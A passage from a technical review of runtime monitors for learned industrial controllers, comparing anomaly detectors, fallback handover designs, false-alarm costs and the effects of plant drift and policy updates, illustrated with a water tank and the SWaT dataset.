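A learned controller can meet unfamiliar conditions, meaning combinations of readings it rarely or never saw in training. The physics can also change, for example when a pump wears out and the same command has a different effect. Or the controller can make a bad decision even though the conditions are familiar and the physics hasn't changed, like the policy that left the inlet valve open when the tank level reached 800 millimetres.

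Reinforcement learning researchers have concentrated on the first two, which they call out-of-distribution conditions. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) defines the term by transitions, the steps from one state to the next under a given action. A transition is out of distribution if its probability in use differs from its probability in training. This can happen because the controller reaches states it rarely met in training, or because the environment responds differently.

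A bad decision in familiar conditions fits neither case. Like the tank equation, a detector built on this definition would miss such a decision, unless the decision took the plant into states that training hadn't covered.

### Comparing predictions with what happens

Some reinforcement-learning methods train the policy with a world model, a neural network that predicts what the system will do next. Developers usually discard this model after training. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) keeps it running alongside the finished policy.

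At every time step, the world model predicts the next 16 steps, including the actions that the policy would choose. Once those steps have passed, the monitor calculates the average error:

e(t) = (1/16) · Σ |x̂(t+i) − x(t+i)|, summed over i = 1 to 16

Here x̂ is the predicted observation and x is the real one. The monitor does the same for the reward. Domberg and Schildbach assume the policy is unreliable wherever the model predicts badly, because both learned from the same data.

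The first tests used simulated robots. A two-legged walker had an error of two or less until gravity was raised by 50 per cent, after which it kept falling over and the error jumped with each fall. A robot arm held a ball at a target position with an error of about 0.4, which rose to about 1.0 when the elbow's gear ratio was tripled. A policy was also trained to land a spacecraft from images alone, and the errors showed up as bright patches where an unexpected push had moved the craft.

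The last test used a real 600-gram quadcopter, which flew around the corners of a one-metre square until someone hit it with a broomstick. The error peaked and then returned to its earlier level once the drone steadied itself. When the same flight was simulated, the error stayed below 0.25 before the blow and rose above 0.5 after it. The real flight was noisier, and the vertical speed never matched the predictions well, probably because the real drone climbed more slowly than the simulated one.

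Domberg and Schildbach report no detection rates or false alarm rates, and a threshold may be hard to choose. When the robot arm first picked up the ball, with nothing wrong, its error peaked at about 1.5. A threshold low enough to catch the faulty elbow at 1.0 would also have raised an alarm during this normal movement. Some other changes did not stand out from the noise in the average error, although they were often visible in individual signals. Domberg and Schildbach therefore suggest monitoring signals separately, as GeCo does.

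They also caution that prediction error doesn't directly measure safety. A small error doesn't mean that the policy is behaving well, either. The world model predicts the policy's own actions, so if the policy regularly made a mistake in training, the monitor would predict both the mistake and the low reward that follows it.

### Detectors for out-of-distribution conditions

*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes the two detectors that became models for later work in this field. PEDM (Haider and colleagues, 2023) trains several neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and uses the difference between the predicted and actual states as its score. DEXTER (Nasvytis and colleagues, 2024) ignores actions. It calculates 794 statistics for each signal over a short window and scores how unusual they are. Nasvytis and colleagues also distinguished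 sensory anomalies, which distort what the controller observes, from semantic anomalies, which change how the environment works.

DEEDEE reduces the 794 statistics to two, the average of the last ten readings and the similarity of the latest reading to the others. Training takes about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. Detectors are usually judged by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous time step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

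DEEDEE and PEDM each do better on different kinds of disturbance. When Aljaafari and colleagues disturbed the movements of a simulated robot arm with noise that carried over from one step to the next, DEEDEE scored between 0.70 and 0.87 and PEDM between 0.50 and 0.55. For four of five severe changes to the arm's commands or physics, PEDM scored between 0.95 and about 0.99, and DEEDEE between 0.65 and 0.72.

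The difference in inputs matters if someone may replace the controller. PEDM takes the action as an input, so its predictions should in principle stay valid under a new policy, as a physical relation would. DEEDEE uses only the states, so a new policy that keeps a tank 100 millimetres lower would change the average reading and could trigger an alarm, even if it ran the plant better.

The detector of Prashant and colleagues is also tied to the policy. It learns to reconstruct the next state from the present one, with the policy's action implied, so it combines plant and controller as the coefficient a − bk does in a plant under feedback. It flags a transition if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold set on a separate calibration set. Prashant and colleagues report up to 17 per cent better detection than earlier methods and describe the detection rate as guaranteed. However, the calibration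 data contain only normal transitions, so the threshold directly controls the false-alarm rate rather than the detection rate.

The newest benchmark, *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), shows that such detectors are far from practical use. It trained one policy to land a simulated spacecraft and then left the policy unchanged. It fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs and tested them on 20 runs for each of nine anomalies. Each anomaly began at step 166 and could last for 334 steps.

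The table gives the results of the detector with the best AUROC for each anomaly. The false positive rate is the share of normal steps flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of anomalous steps. The delay is the average number of steps before the detector raises an alarm at its own, separately chosen threshold. Runs without an alarm count as 334 steps.

| Anomaly | AUROC | False positive rate | Delay (steps) |
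|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.1 |
| Sensors dropping out | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.0 |
| Readings shifted to a new range | 0.997 | 0.006 | 0.0 |
| Delayed readings | 0.697 | 0.846 | 322.8 |
| Stuck engine command | 0.919 | 0.509 | 45.3 |
| Larger movements per step | 0.927 | 0.170 | 297.3 |
| Larger movements with the main engine only | 0.636 | 0.876 | 334.0 |
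| Movements that grow gradually | 0.869 | 0.487 | 326.1 |

Most sensor faults were easy to detect, but changes in physics were much harder. PEDM had the best average AUROC, at 0.874, but with a threshold that catches 95 per cent of anomalous steps, it would also flag 38 per cent of normal ones. In a plant that runs around the clock, that would be about nine hours of false alarms a day. At its own threshold, PEDM took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm.

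PEDM was slow because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score in a set of normal data. Unlike GeCo, it doesn't add up errors over time, so a run of small errors triggers no alarm. Keeping a running total isn't enough by itself, though. The benchmark's CUSUM detector keeps one and scored only 0.495, although it adds up a single statistic, while GeCo adds up one for each signal.

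Mittag and colleagues created the nine anomalies by altering the sensors, the engines or the physics. The same competent policy chose the actions throughout, so none of the anomalies is a bad decision.

### Relations mined from training data

Conformance constraints are closer in form to mined invariants. In *Conformance Constraint Discovery*, Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues (2020) mine linear relations from a model's training data and use them to judge when to trust the model's output.

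Predicting flight delays illustrates the idea. A model trained only on daytime flights made errors more than four times as large on overnight flights. In the training data, arrival time minus departure time was always close to the flight's duration. Overnight flights break this relation because their arrival time, written as a time of day, is earlier than their departure time.

The algorithm looks for weighted sums of the columns that hardly vary, which it does in five steps:

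1. It keeps the numerical columns and adds a column of ones.
2. It multiplies the transposed table by the table itself and finds the eigenvectors of the result. This is a variant of principal component analysis. Each eigenvector supplies one set of weights, and so one weighted sum F.
3. It calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each F over the training data, and sets the limits at μ − 4σ and μ + 4σ.
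4. For a new row, it measures how far F lies outside the limits, divides this distance by σ to get z, and scores the violation as 1 − e^(−z). The score is zero inside the limits and approaches one far outside them.
5. It combines the scores in a weighted average. Before scaling, each weight is 1 / log(2 + σ), so the sums that vary least count most.

Fariha and colleagues keep the principal components that vary least, whereas analysts normally keep those that vary most. They do this because a model may implicitly rely on a weighted sum of variables that is nearly constant in training.

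For the four daytime flights in their example, arrival minus departure minus duration is 0, −5, 5 and −2 minutes. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 3.6, so the limits are roughly −15 and 14. An overnight flight that leaves at 22:30 and arrives at 06:10, with a listed duration of 458 minutes, gives −1,438. That is almost 400 standard deviations from the mean, and the violation score is practically 1.

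The same method could find the tank equation if each row contained the current level, the previous level and the two flows, because the sum "level − previous level − 0.192 · inflow + 0.197 · outflow" would hardly vary.

The relation between flight times is regime-bound, so it would cause false alarms in a plant monitor. For a learned model, however, an alarm is useful when conditions fall outside the training data, even if nothing is wrong with the flight. Engineers who want to detect when a learned controller is in unfamiliar conditions may therefore want to keep regime-bound relations, provided they mine them from the controller's training data and not from a log made under the old PLC.

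Fariha and colleagues suggest using the constraints in a self-driving car, where a violation would alert the driver to take over, but their case studies covered the reliability of predictions and changes in datasets, not control. The constraints also use only the model's inputs, so two policies that received the same readings would get the same score, even if one was about to open the wrong valve.

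### Estimating the risk of a bad outcome

A monitor can catch bad decisions if someone first defines a bad outcome. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a system will violate a stated safety condition within a set number of steps. For a landing aircraft, the condition might be a minimum distance from vehicles on the runway.

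Their monitor uses a hidden Markov model, which lists the possible states of a system and the probability of moving from each state to the next. The states are hidden because the monitor sees only noisy observations of them. Skurka and colleagues replace each probability with an interval, which narrows as recorded runs come in. As long as the new data agree with the old interval, each of its two bounds changes by the same formula:

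new bound = (n · old bound + k) / (n + N)

N is the number of new visits to the first state, k is the number of those visits that the second state followed, and n is the number of visits the old bound counts as. If the new data contradict the interval, the method gives the old bound less weight.

In an invented example, the probability of moving from "nearly full with the valve open" to "overflowing" has a starting interval of 0.01 to 0.99, with n = 10. If one of 20 visits leads to an overflow, the interval becomes 0.04 to 0.36. If five of 100 visits do, it becomes 0.05 to 0.14. An ordinary estimate would be 0.05 in both cases. The monitor calculates the highest risk the intervals allow, so it is more cautious about rarely visited states.

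In a simulation where one robot must avoid another, a model with ordinary probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half of the test sequences, while the more cautious model with intervals almost never did. Two model-free methods, which learned to predict risk directly from the observations, were much less accurate.

The method becomes difficult to use as systems grow. On a robot problem with 2,161 states, each risk estimate took 20 milliseconds, compared with 0.003 milliseconds for a simple regression. On an airport problem with 10,760 states, none of the methods came close to the true risk. On one with 21,520 states, the computation did not finish within 12 hours. Skurka and colleagues also assume that the engineer knows which states exist. When they hid some of the variables from the learner, the monitor was less accurate and on one problem sometimes underestimated the risk.

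The test systems were Markov models of aircraft, robots and a board game, not trained controllers. With a learned policy, the transition probabilities would describe the plant and the policy together. If the policy often let the tank overflow from a certain state, the monitor would learn to treat that state as dangerous, even if it was familiar. But after the policy was updated, the old probabilities could lead the monitor to overestimate or underestimate the danger.

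The table shows what each method can detect in principle, based on how it works. Only some of the entries have experimental support.

| Method | Unfamiliar conditions | Changed physics | Bad decision in familiar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (Domberg and Schildbach) | Yes | Yes | No |
| PEDM | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| DEEDEE (Aljaafari and colleagues) | Yes | If it alters the signals enough | No |
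| Transition reconstruction (Prashant and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conformance constraints (Fariha and colleagues) | Yes | If each row includes the previous state | No |
| Interval Markov model (Skurka and colleagues) | Partly, through wide intervals | No, until it learns from new runs | Yes, for a stated bad outcome |

Monitors based on mathematical safety certificates, such as those in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024), can also catch a policy's own mistakes, but they too require someone to specify the property to check.

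### What happens after an alarm

In the monitors described so far, an alarm sends a message to an operator. A monitor can also halt the policy until a person intervenes, as *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes for robots. A plant or a vehicle often can't wait for a person, so engineers let the monitor act by itself.

In the Simplex design, a monitor switches control from an untrusted controller to a simpler one that engineers have verified. Al-Eryani traces the design to Seto, Sha and their colleagues in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), and notes that others later developed it for aircraft, autonomous vehicles and neural controllers. Nobody has to verify the neural network, because the guarantee depends only on the fallback controller and the switching condition, both of which can be small and predictable.

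The handover has to happen while the fallback can still prevent harm. In the overflow example, suppose the old PLC needs ten seconds to close the valve, during which the water rises about five millimetres. The rim is at 1,000 millimetres, so the PLC must take over before the level reaches 995.

A shield intervenes more narrowly by blocking individual unsafe actions. If the policy tries to keep valve MV101 open above 900 millimetres, the shield closes it but leaves the pump and all later decisions to the policy.

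Both designs normally use conditions that an engineer has stated. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) enforced limits on position and velocity while neural networks trained by reinforcement learning flew drones that stood in for spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using language models and similar systems to help build such safeguards, but the conditions for a handover still come from formally specified properties.

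Mined relations would be a poor substitute, because they describe what usually happened, not what must never happen. Suppose a monitor hands control to the old PLC whenever the rule "low ⇒ open" fails, and the new policy would refill the tank at 400 millimetres. When the level falls just below 500, the valve is still closed, so the rule fails and the PLC takes over and opens it. The level never falls to the policy's better refill point, so in effect the old controller still decides when to refill the tank.

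Relations mined from the new policy's own log can cause the opposite problem. For example, one relation might be that the valve is closed whenever the level is between 450 and 500 and falling. If a temporary fault triggers a handover, the PLC will open the valve at 500, as it always has. This breaks the relation, so the alarm continues after the fault has gone, and a monitor that waits for all relations to hold may not return control to the policy. Nobody appears to have tested either arrangement, but both outcomes follow from the rules.

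### What a false handover costs

A false alarm wastes a few minutes of an operator's time if it only triggers a message, but if it triggers a handover, the system loses whatever benefit the learned controller would have provided until it regains control, and the switch itself may do harm.

Suppose each alarm puts the fallback in charge for one hour, and another alarm restarts the hour. If false alarms arrive at random at an average of r per hour, the fallback runs the plant for this fraction of the time:

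1 − e^(−r)

GeCo's four false alarms on SWaT in about five days give r = 0.033, so the fallback would run 3 per cent of the time. With the rule miner, which raised roughly 40 false alarms a day, the fallback would run 81 per cent of the time. If the learned controller saved 20 per cent of fan energy, as Meta's did in its pilot, the average saving would fall to 19.3 per cent with GeCo and 3.8 per cent with the rule miner. These alarm rates come from a water plant with a fixed controller, so they give only a rough idea of the scale of the problem.

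Whether handovers are worthwhile also depends on how rare real emergencies are. GeCo's rate amounts to about 292 false alarms a year. If the plant has one real emergency a year and the monitor always catches it, only one alarm in 293 is real. Preventing that emergency must then be worth more than 292 false handovers cost. If each costs an hour's savings, the total is about 12 days of savings a year, which most plant owners would accept to avoid a serious accident. If the alarms were instead sent to an operator as messages, they would take about ten hours a year to handle, at two minutes each.

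False alarms matter more when the fallback is disruptive or dangerous. Domberg and Schildbach mention an emergency stop as a possible response to a large prediction error. A robot arm can usually stop safely, but a drone that cuts its motors in mid-air will crash, so a false alarm would cause the accident the monitor was meant to prevent. At Yokkaichi, the obvious fallback is manual control, so frequent false alarms would force staff to resume it at unpredictable times.

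Shields make false alarms less harmful. A shield that wrongly keeps the valve shut for a few seconds barely affects the tank. But a shield has to block a specific action, and a large residual in a mined equation doesn't show which one.

Engineers can reduce false handovers by making the monitor less sensitive, but Al-Eryani points out that this uses up part of the safety margin. In the tank, raising the handover limit from 900 to 910 millimetres to allow for a noisy level meter gives the fallback 20 seconds less to act. This is acceptable only when the limit is far enough from the dangerous level.

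### When the measurements may be false

The Simplex guarantee normally assumes that the monitor either knows the plant's true state or makes random errors at a known rate. An attacker who falsifies readings breaks this assumption. Al-Eryani examined when a monitor can still evaluate the switching condition, using mobile networks as the example.

Whether a monitor can separate safe runs from dangerous ones depends on whether the remaining accurate measurements are enough to show which side of the safety limit the plant is on. Suppose a tank has two level meters, one of which may be false, and they show 700 and 990 millimetres. The tank may be safe or about to overflow, and no algorithm can determine which from these readings alone. Any monitor must therefore either interrupt some safe runs or miss some dangerous ones. With three meters and at most one false, the two that agree show the true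 level. A single meter that the attacker can't influence would also be enough.

Al-Eryani proved that this kind of redundancy is both necessary and sufficient when the measurements have no noise. It is still necessary with noise, because without it a safe run and an unsafe run can produce identical readings. The monitor only has to reconstruct the part of the state that matters for safety, so it may tolerate more false measurements than a system that must reconstruct the whole state.

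If there is too little redundancy, a monitor can still hand over control whenever any state that fits the readings is unsafe. This avoids missing a dangerous run but causes more false handovers. An attacker who can actually push the plant close to its limit can also force a handover without falsifying any measurement.

Mined physical relations could supply some of the missing redundancy. If the attacker can falsify the level meter but not the flow meters, the tank equation exposes a level reading that jumps or drifts away from what the flows allow. But the equation predicts only changes in level, so it can't reveal a constant error already present when the monitor started.

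## What happens to the monitor when the plant changes?

Pumps wear out, technicians recalibrate meters, and customers start using water at different times. Any of these can set off a monitor even if nobody has changed the control program. Physical relations offer only partial protection because, although they don't depend on the controller, they do depend on the pumps, pipes and meters.

### Three changes to one tank

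Suppose a technician finds that the inflow meter FIT101 reads too low and recalibrates it, so that it shows 3.0 cubic metres per hour where it used to show 2.5. The actual inflow has not changed, so the correct inflow coefficient falls from 0.192 to 0.16. During a refill with the pump off, the old equation now predicts that the level will rise by 0.585 millimetres a second. It actually rises by 0.489, which leaves a residual of about 0.1.

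With the drift of 0.2 used earlier, this residual is too small to build up in GeCo's running total. In a quieter plant with a drift of 0.05 and the same threshold of 6, the alarm would come a little over two minutes into every long refill. A real leak of half a cubic metre per hour would produce the same readings, so an operator would need the maintenance records to tell the two apart.

The equation still holds under a new demand pattern, but regime-bound rules can fail. For example, one rule from the ten-row log is that valve MV101 is open whenever pump P101 is off. If lower demand stopped the pump for an hour twice a day while the valve was shut, this rule would fail for 7,200 seconds a day, which alone would give the monitor a false positive rate of over 8 per cent.

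Suppose the plant's owner replaces P101 with a stronger pump that moves 3.0 cubic metres per hour instead of 2.5. The level equation still holds, because it uses the measured outflow. But with the valve shut, the level now falls by 0.59 millimetres a second instead of 0.49, so any mined relation that contains the old rate is wrong. If the plant had no outflow meter, GeCo might have used the pump's on-off state in the level equation, and that equation would fail too. Pump wear also changes the flow, but it reduces it gradually over months.

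| Change | Level equation | Level low ⇒ valve open | Pump off ⇒ valve open | Only pump running ⇒ level falls at 0.49 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated inflow meter | Wrong coefficient | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| New demand pattern | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Stronger pump | Holds | Holds | May fail, because the pump stops at new times | Fails |

The combination of failed relations is therefore a clue to what has changed. These entries follow from how the tank works, not from an experiment.

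### Conditions missing from the log

Some apparent changes in the plant are operating conditions that the log never covered, which is why Feng and colleagues want a large log that spans the plant's whole operating profile. Their WADI log covered 14 normal days, each with a demand profile running from low to high peaks, but it could not show how the plant behaves in another season or during rare maintenance.

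A short log can easily miss an infrequent operation. If an operation happens at random about once every 30 days, the probability that it is absent from a seven-day log is e^(−7/30), or about 79 per cent. The first time the operation happens after the monitor is installed, it may break many rules at once.

### SWaT from 2015 to 2019

Koistinen and colleagues trained a monitor on the 2015 SWaT log and ran it on logs from 2017 and 2019 to test how its performance changes over time. Their detector is a graph neural network, not a rule miner. It treats each of the plant's 51 sensors and actuators as a node and learns how much weight to give the other signals when it estimates each one. Every ten seconds, it averages the errors over all signals to get the anomaly score s(t). It can list the signals with the largest errors, but it has no readable rule or equation that an engineer could correct.

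To set the alarm threshold, Koistinen and colleagues used normal data that they had kept out of training. They calculated how much the score rose from each reading to the next:

c(t) = max(0, s(t) − s(t−1))

They then chose a threshold that only 0.1 per cent of these rises exceeded. This conformal threshold limits the false positive rate without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution, but it does assume that past and future normal data are exchangeable (statistically interchangeable).

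Suppose there are 6,000 calibration values and the threshold is the sixth largest. If a new normal value is interchangeable with them, it is equally likely to take any of the 6,001 places in the combined ranking. Its probability of ranking in the top six is 6/6,001, or about 0.1 per cent.

In a plant, this assumption is at best roughly true. The calibration data covered less than a day, and any later wear or recalibration makes new data differ from it. A stricter limit on false alarms also needs a longer log. To allow only one false alarm in a million readings, engineers would need at least a million normal readings for calibration, which would take 116 days at one reading every ten seconds.

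The results show how badly the assumption failed:

| Network trained on | Threshold set on | Tested on | False positive rate | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2015 | 2015 | 0.001 | 20 of 41 attacks |
| 2015 | 2015 | 2017 | About 0.01 | No attacks in the log |
| 2015 | 2017 | 2019 | Back under control | Poor |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2019 | Under control | Poor |

In 2017 the false positive rate was about ten times what was intended, which meant three to four alarms an hour. Most came from the same few sensors, especially AIT201, a water-quality analyser. Koistinen and colleagues did not examine those signals in detail, so the cause could be an ageing sensor, a recalibration or a change in the water.

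Recalibrating the threshold on 2017 data brought the false positive rate back down, but the detector no longer caught attacks effectively. Training a new network on the 2017 data had the same result. Koistinen and colleagues don't report how many attacks the detector caught in either test. A version that used network traffic instead of sensor readings caught two of six attacks.

The 2019 tests were very small, however. Each log covers four hours and contains five or six attacks. At the intended rate, three hours of normal operation should produce about one false alarm, so the logs can barely confirm that the false-alarm rate was under control. The evidence of lost detection is also weak. The network-traffic version had caught only about half of the attacks in 2015, and a detector with a 50 per cent chance of catching each attack would catch two or fewer of six about a third of the time.

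### Why a new threshold may not be enough

A conformal threshold controls only the false positive rate. If the detector's score were a random number, recalibration would still produce the intended rate, but the alarms would be useless.

Recalibration can also hide attacks when one signal gets noisier. As an invented example, suppose the old threshold was 0.2 and errors in AIT201 now often raise the average score by 0.4. The new threshold would have to be above 0.4, so an attack elsewhere that raises the score by 0.3 would no longer trigger an alarm. Koistinen and colleagues did not test this explanation. GeCo should be less vulnerable because it has a separate threshold for each signal, so a noisy analyser would mainly affect its own equation and any others that use its readings.

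After the flow meter is recalibrated, adjusting a threshold and repairing a relation have different effects. In the quieter plant, raising GeCo's drift from 0.05 to 0.15 would stop the false alarms during refills. But a leak of half a cubic metre per hour while the valve is shut leaves a residual of only 0.1, so the monitor would miss it. Changing the coefficient to 0.16 instead would stop the false alarms, and the monitor would still detect the leak.

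Koistinen and colleagues take the failure of recalibration as indirect evidence of concept drift, a change in the relations between signals. They recommend retraining in such cases. But their retrained network also did poorly, and concept drift between 2015 and 2017 cannot explain that. The plant may have changed again before 2019, the 2019 attacks may have been harder to detect, or the sample may have been too small.

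### Did the controller stay the same?

The earlier paper *A Statistical Analysis Framework for ICS Process Datasets* (Turrin, Erba and colleagues, 2020) gives a better idea of how much SWaT changed. It compared each sensor's values in different logs, leaving out attack periods, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if the tank level is below 600 millimetres for 30 per cent of one log and 55 per cent of another, the gap is at least 0.25. A sensor passed if its gap was under 0.20 and the difference was not statistically significant.

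They also listed every combination of actuator states in each log, such as "valve open, pump off", and counted how many occurred in other logs.

| Logs compared | Sensors that passed | Combinations in the second log that also occur in the first |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT, 2015 normal days and 2015 attack days | 6 of 25 | 53% |
| SWaT, 2015 and 2017 normal days | 2 of 25 | Under 0.01% |
| SWaT, 2017 normal days and July 2019 attack period | 2 of 25 | 50% |
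| SWaT, 2017 normal days and December 2019 attack period | 3 of 25 | 0% |
| WADI, normal days and attack days | 69 of 84 | 83% |
| BATADAL (original release), normal and attack periods | 30 of 31 | 97% |

SWaT was unstable even within a single release. In *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) found that AIT201, the sensor behind many of the 2017 false alarms, had very different values in the training and test parts of the 2015 data. It was therefore unstable within days as well as over years. The tank level LIT101 was very similar in both parts. Part of the reason for the instability may be that the plant stayed disturbed for a long time after each attack, while the dataset labelled those rows as normal.

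The 2015 and 2017 logs share almost no combinations, partly because the labelling changed. Turrin and colleagues note that later releases introduced a new value, 2, for actuator states. The new value can't explain why the December 2019 log shares no combinations with the 2017 one. They suspect that someone had reconfigured the control logic or was operating the plant differently.

They therefore ask dataset creators to publish the controller's settings with each log. Without those settings, readers of the SWaT results can't separate the effects of an ageing plant from those of a new control program. The tenfold rise in false alarms may include both.

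Turrin and colleagues also suggest that engineers consider removing sensors whose distribution has changed. On the 2015 data, this could mean removing 19 of SWaT's 25 sensors. Removing them would often be unnecessary for a monitor based on equations, because covariate shift leaves the equations intact.

### What is known about mined relations

Neither Feng and colleagues nor Wolsing and colleagues tested their mined relations on SWaT logs from later years. The 2015 data still provide some evidence, because so many sensors changed between the normal days and the attack days.

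GeCo raised only four false alarms on those attack days. In the test by Shi and colleagues, it stayed close to its intended false positive rate, while four neural-network detectors far exceeded theirs. We would expect this if the plant moved into new conditions while most of its physical relations stayed the same. The results support using simple equations under covariate shift, at least over a few days in one plant.

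Mined rules can fail even when each signal keeps the same range and frequencies, because a rule depends on how signals combine. In BATADAL, 30 of 31 sensors passed the test Turrin and colleagues propose, which checks sensors one at a time, yet the rule miner raised 865 false alarms. An engineer who relied on that test would miss such failures.

Wolsing and colleagues expect that changes in a plant will sometimes require retraining GeCo. A new log from a working plant may contain faults or unnoticed attacks. To test the effect of this, they added the first part of each dataset's test log, including two attacks, to the training data and tested GeCo on the rest. The ordinary F1 score fell by 4 points on average. The decline was largest on HAI, where F1 fell by 9 points and the share of attacks detected fell by 12 points. On SWaT, GeCo detected slightly more attacks than before.

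False alarms fell by 10 on SWaT and 18 on HAI. These reductions are larger than the total false alarms in the main results (4 and 8), so the two experiments must have used different settings or ways of counting. An attack in the training data can raise the highest running total, and with it the alarm threshold, which could explain the drop. The added data also contained more normal operation, which may have helped. This experiment tested the effect of contaminated data rather than a changed plant.

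A full search for new equations took 47 days for WADI, which is too slow to repeat after every repair. But if GeCo kept the same signals in each equation and only refitted the coefficients, WADI would need 122 fits of about seven seconds each, or 14 minutes on one processor thread. SWaT would take about three minutes. Refitting would correct the flow-meter coefficient, but it would not help if a repair had changed which signals affect each other. Wolsing and colleagues did not test this approach.

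Researchers could test how well the rules hold up over time using the SWaT logs and rules that SUTD publishes. Running the 2015 rules on normal periods from later releases would show which still held, although unrecorded changes to the control program would make the results harder to interpret.

### A fault or a healthy change?

Some monitors update themselves as new data arrive. Raeiszadeh, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues propose one for factories in *Real-Time Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Industrial IoT Environments* (2026). They expect drift there as sensors age and are replaced, but they tested the monitor on network-traffic data. A monitor that updates automatically may learn to treat a fault as normal. If a pump slowly loses power and the monitor keeps refitting its equations, the residuals may stay small until the pump fails.

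In *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026) tried to help operators tell a failure from a change in normal operation. Their example is a steel mill that rolls metal strip thinner in four stages. When the mill switches to a different product, forces and motor currents change, and an ordinary anomaly detector may mistake the new product for a fault.

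One study used 10,000 samples from a simulator based on measurements from a real mill. The first 8,000 came from the main product. Four blocks of 500 followed, containing a second product, the second product again but with a failing bearing on stand 2, a third product, and a fourth. Four common anomaly detectors, trained on the main product, tended to flag the new products as well as the failure.

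Their own method has three steps:

1. It estimates how far recent data have moved from a reference period, and adds up the evidence until it crosses a threshold. This marks a change but doesn't show whether it is healthy.
2. It adapts a classifier to the new data in batches of 50 samples. The classifier separates normal samples from anomalous ones and needs some labelled examples.
3. It calculates SHAP values, which measure how much each signal contributed to the classifier's predictions, and plots them for an operator.

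The method detected all four changes, each 10 to 50 samples late. During the bearing failure, the typical SHAP values for motor current and torque on stand 2 were clearly lower than for any healthy product. An expert from the mill had already named current and torque as the signals most relevant to bearing damage. The final decision was left to a person. When Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues tried to detect the shift in SHAP values automatically, they found it on stand 2 but also got probable false alarms for torque on stands 3 and 4.

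This was one simulated failure in one type of plant, so it doesn't show how often an operator would make the right decision. The method also needs labelled anomalies, which plant owners seldom have soon after a change. Mined physical relations could provide evidence without them. If a new product changed the load on a motor but the usual relation between torque and current still held, a healthy change would be more likely than an electrical fault. But a failing bearing might also leave that relation intact, because extra friction could raise torque and current together.

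## What happens when the controller keeps learning?

A controller that is still learning changes the data in a different way from a worn pump or a recalibrated meter, because its own decisions produce much of what the monitor reads. Suppose a row of the log records the plant in state s, the controller choosing action u and the plant moving to state s′. The probability of such a row is a product of three factors:

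p(s, u, s′) = d(s) · π(u | s) · p(s′ | s, u)

Here d(s) is how often the plant is in state s, π(u | s) is how likely the policy is to choose u in that state, and p(s′ | s, u) is how the plant responds. A worn pump changes p, whereas a policy update changes π and also d, because different decisions lead the plant into different states. Physical relations describe p, so they should still hold after an update. Control-logic relations describe π and regime-bound relations depend on d, so one overnight update can break many relations of both kinds at once.

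Mittag and colleagues had to allow for this when they built their benchmark. They could add sensor faults to recordings of finished runs, but they had to rerun the simulator for engine faults and changed physics, because the states the spacecraft reached depended on how the policy reacted.

Successive updates may also keep changing the controller's behaviour in the same direction. For example, if the reward penalises pump starts, each round of training may let the tank level swing a little further than the last. Engineers can respond by freezing the mined relations, mining new ones after every update, letting the monitor adapt continuously, or keeping only relations that held under several policies.

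### Freezing the relations

The tank equation can safely stay unchanged, but the rule that valve MV101 is open when the level is low can't. The policy that refills at 400 millimetres already breaks that rule for about 14 minutes a day. If another update lowers the refill point to 350 millimetres and the tank still refills four times a day, the rule will be broken for almost 21 minutes a day. By then operators will probably ignore the rule or switch it off.

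One advantage of frozen relations is that they show how far the controller has moved from a version someone approved, even after many small updates.

### Mining again after every update

Engineers could instead mine a new set of relations from each new policy's log, but a policy that changes every night leaves only four refills in its log. By the formula used earlier for clean logs, a rule that held in all four could still fail in up to 53 per cent of refills. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent would require about 300 refills, or 75 days, under an unchanged policy. A simulator could produce 300 refills in minutes, but the mined relations would describe the simulator rather than the real process.

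Mining again also accepts whatever the new policy does, even if it now fills the tank to 950 millimetres.

Comparing the old and new rules before discarding the old ones would help. An engineer can check in a minute whether "closed above 800" should have become "closed above 950". But the larger rule set that Feng and colleagues mined from SWaT has 17,737 rules, so a full comparison might be too long to read, and the engineer might look only at rules that end in an actuator. Someone also needs the authority to accept the change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar machines, recommends settling this in advance by writing down, for each monitored condition, the assumption it checks, the response and its deadline, and who confirms or resolves an event.

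### Adapting continuously

An adaptive monitor can compare a signal with a reference that slowly follows it. Suppose a learned policy holds a tank near 700 millimetres, and the monitor raises an alarm when the level x is more than h millimetres from the reference r. Every minute, the reference moves a fraction L of the way towards the level:

r(t+1) = r(t) + L · (x(t) − r(t))

Now suppose the policy lets the level rise by d millimetres every minute. The gap g between level and reference follows:

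g(t+1) = (1 − L) · g(t) + d

Each minute, the reference closes a fraction L of the gap and the drift adds d. The two balance when L · g = d, so the gap settles at d / L. If it starts at zero, it approaches this value from below and never passes it. The monitor therefore stays silent as long as:

d ≤ L · h

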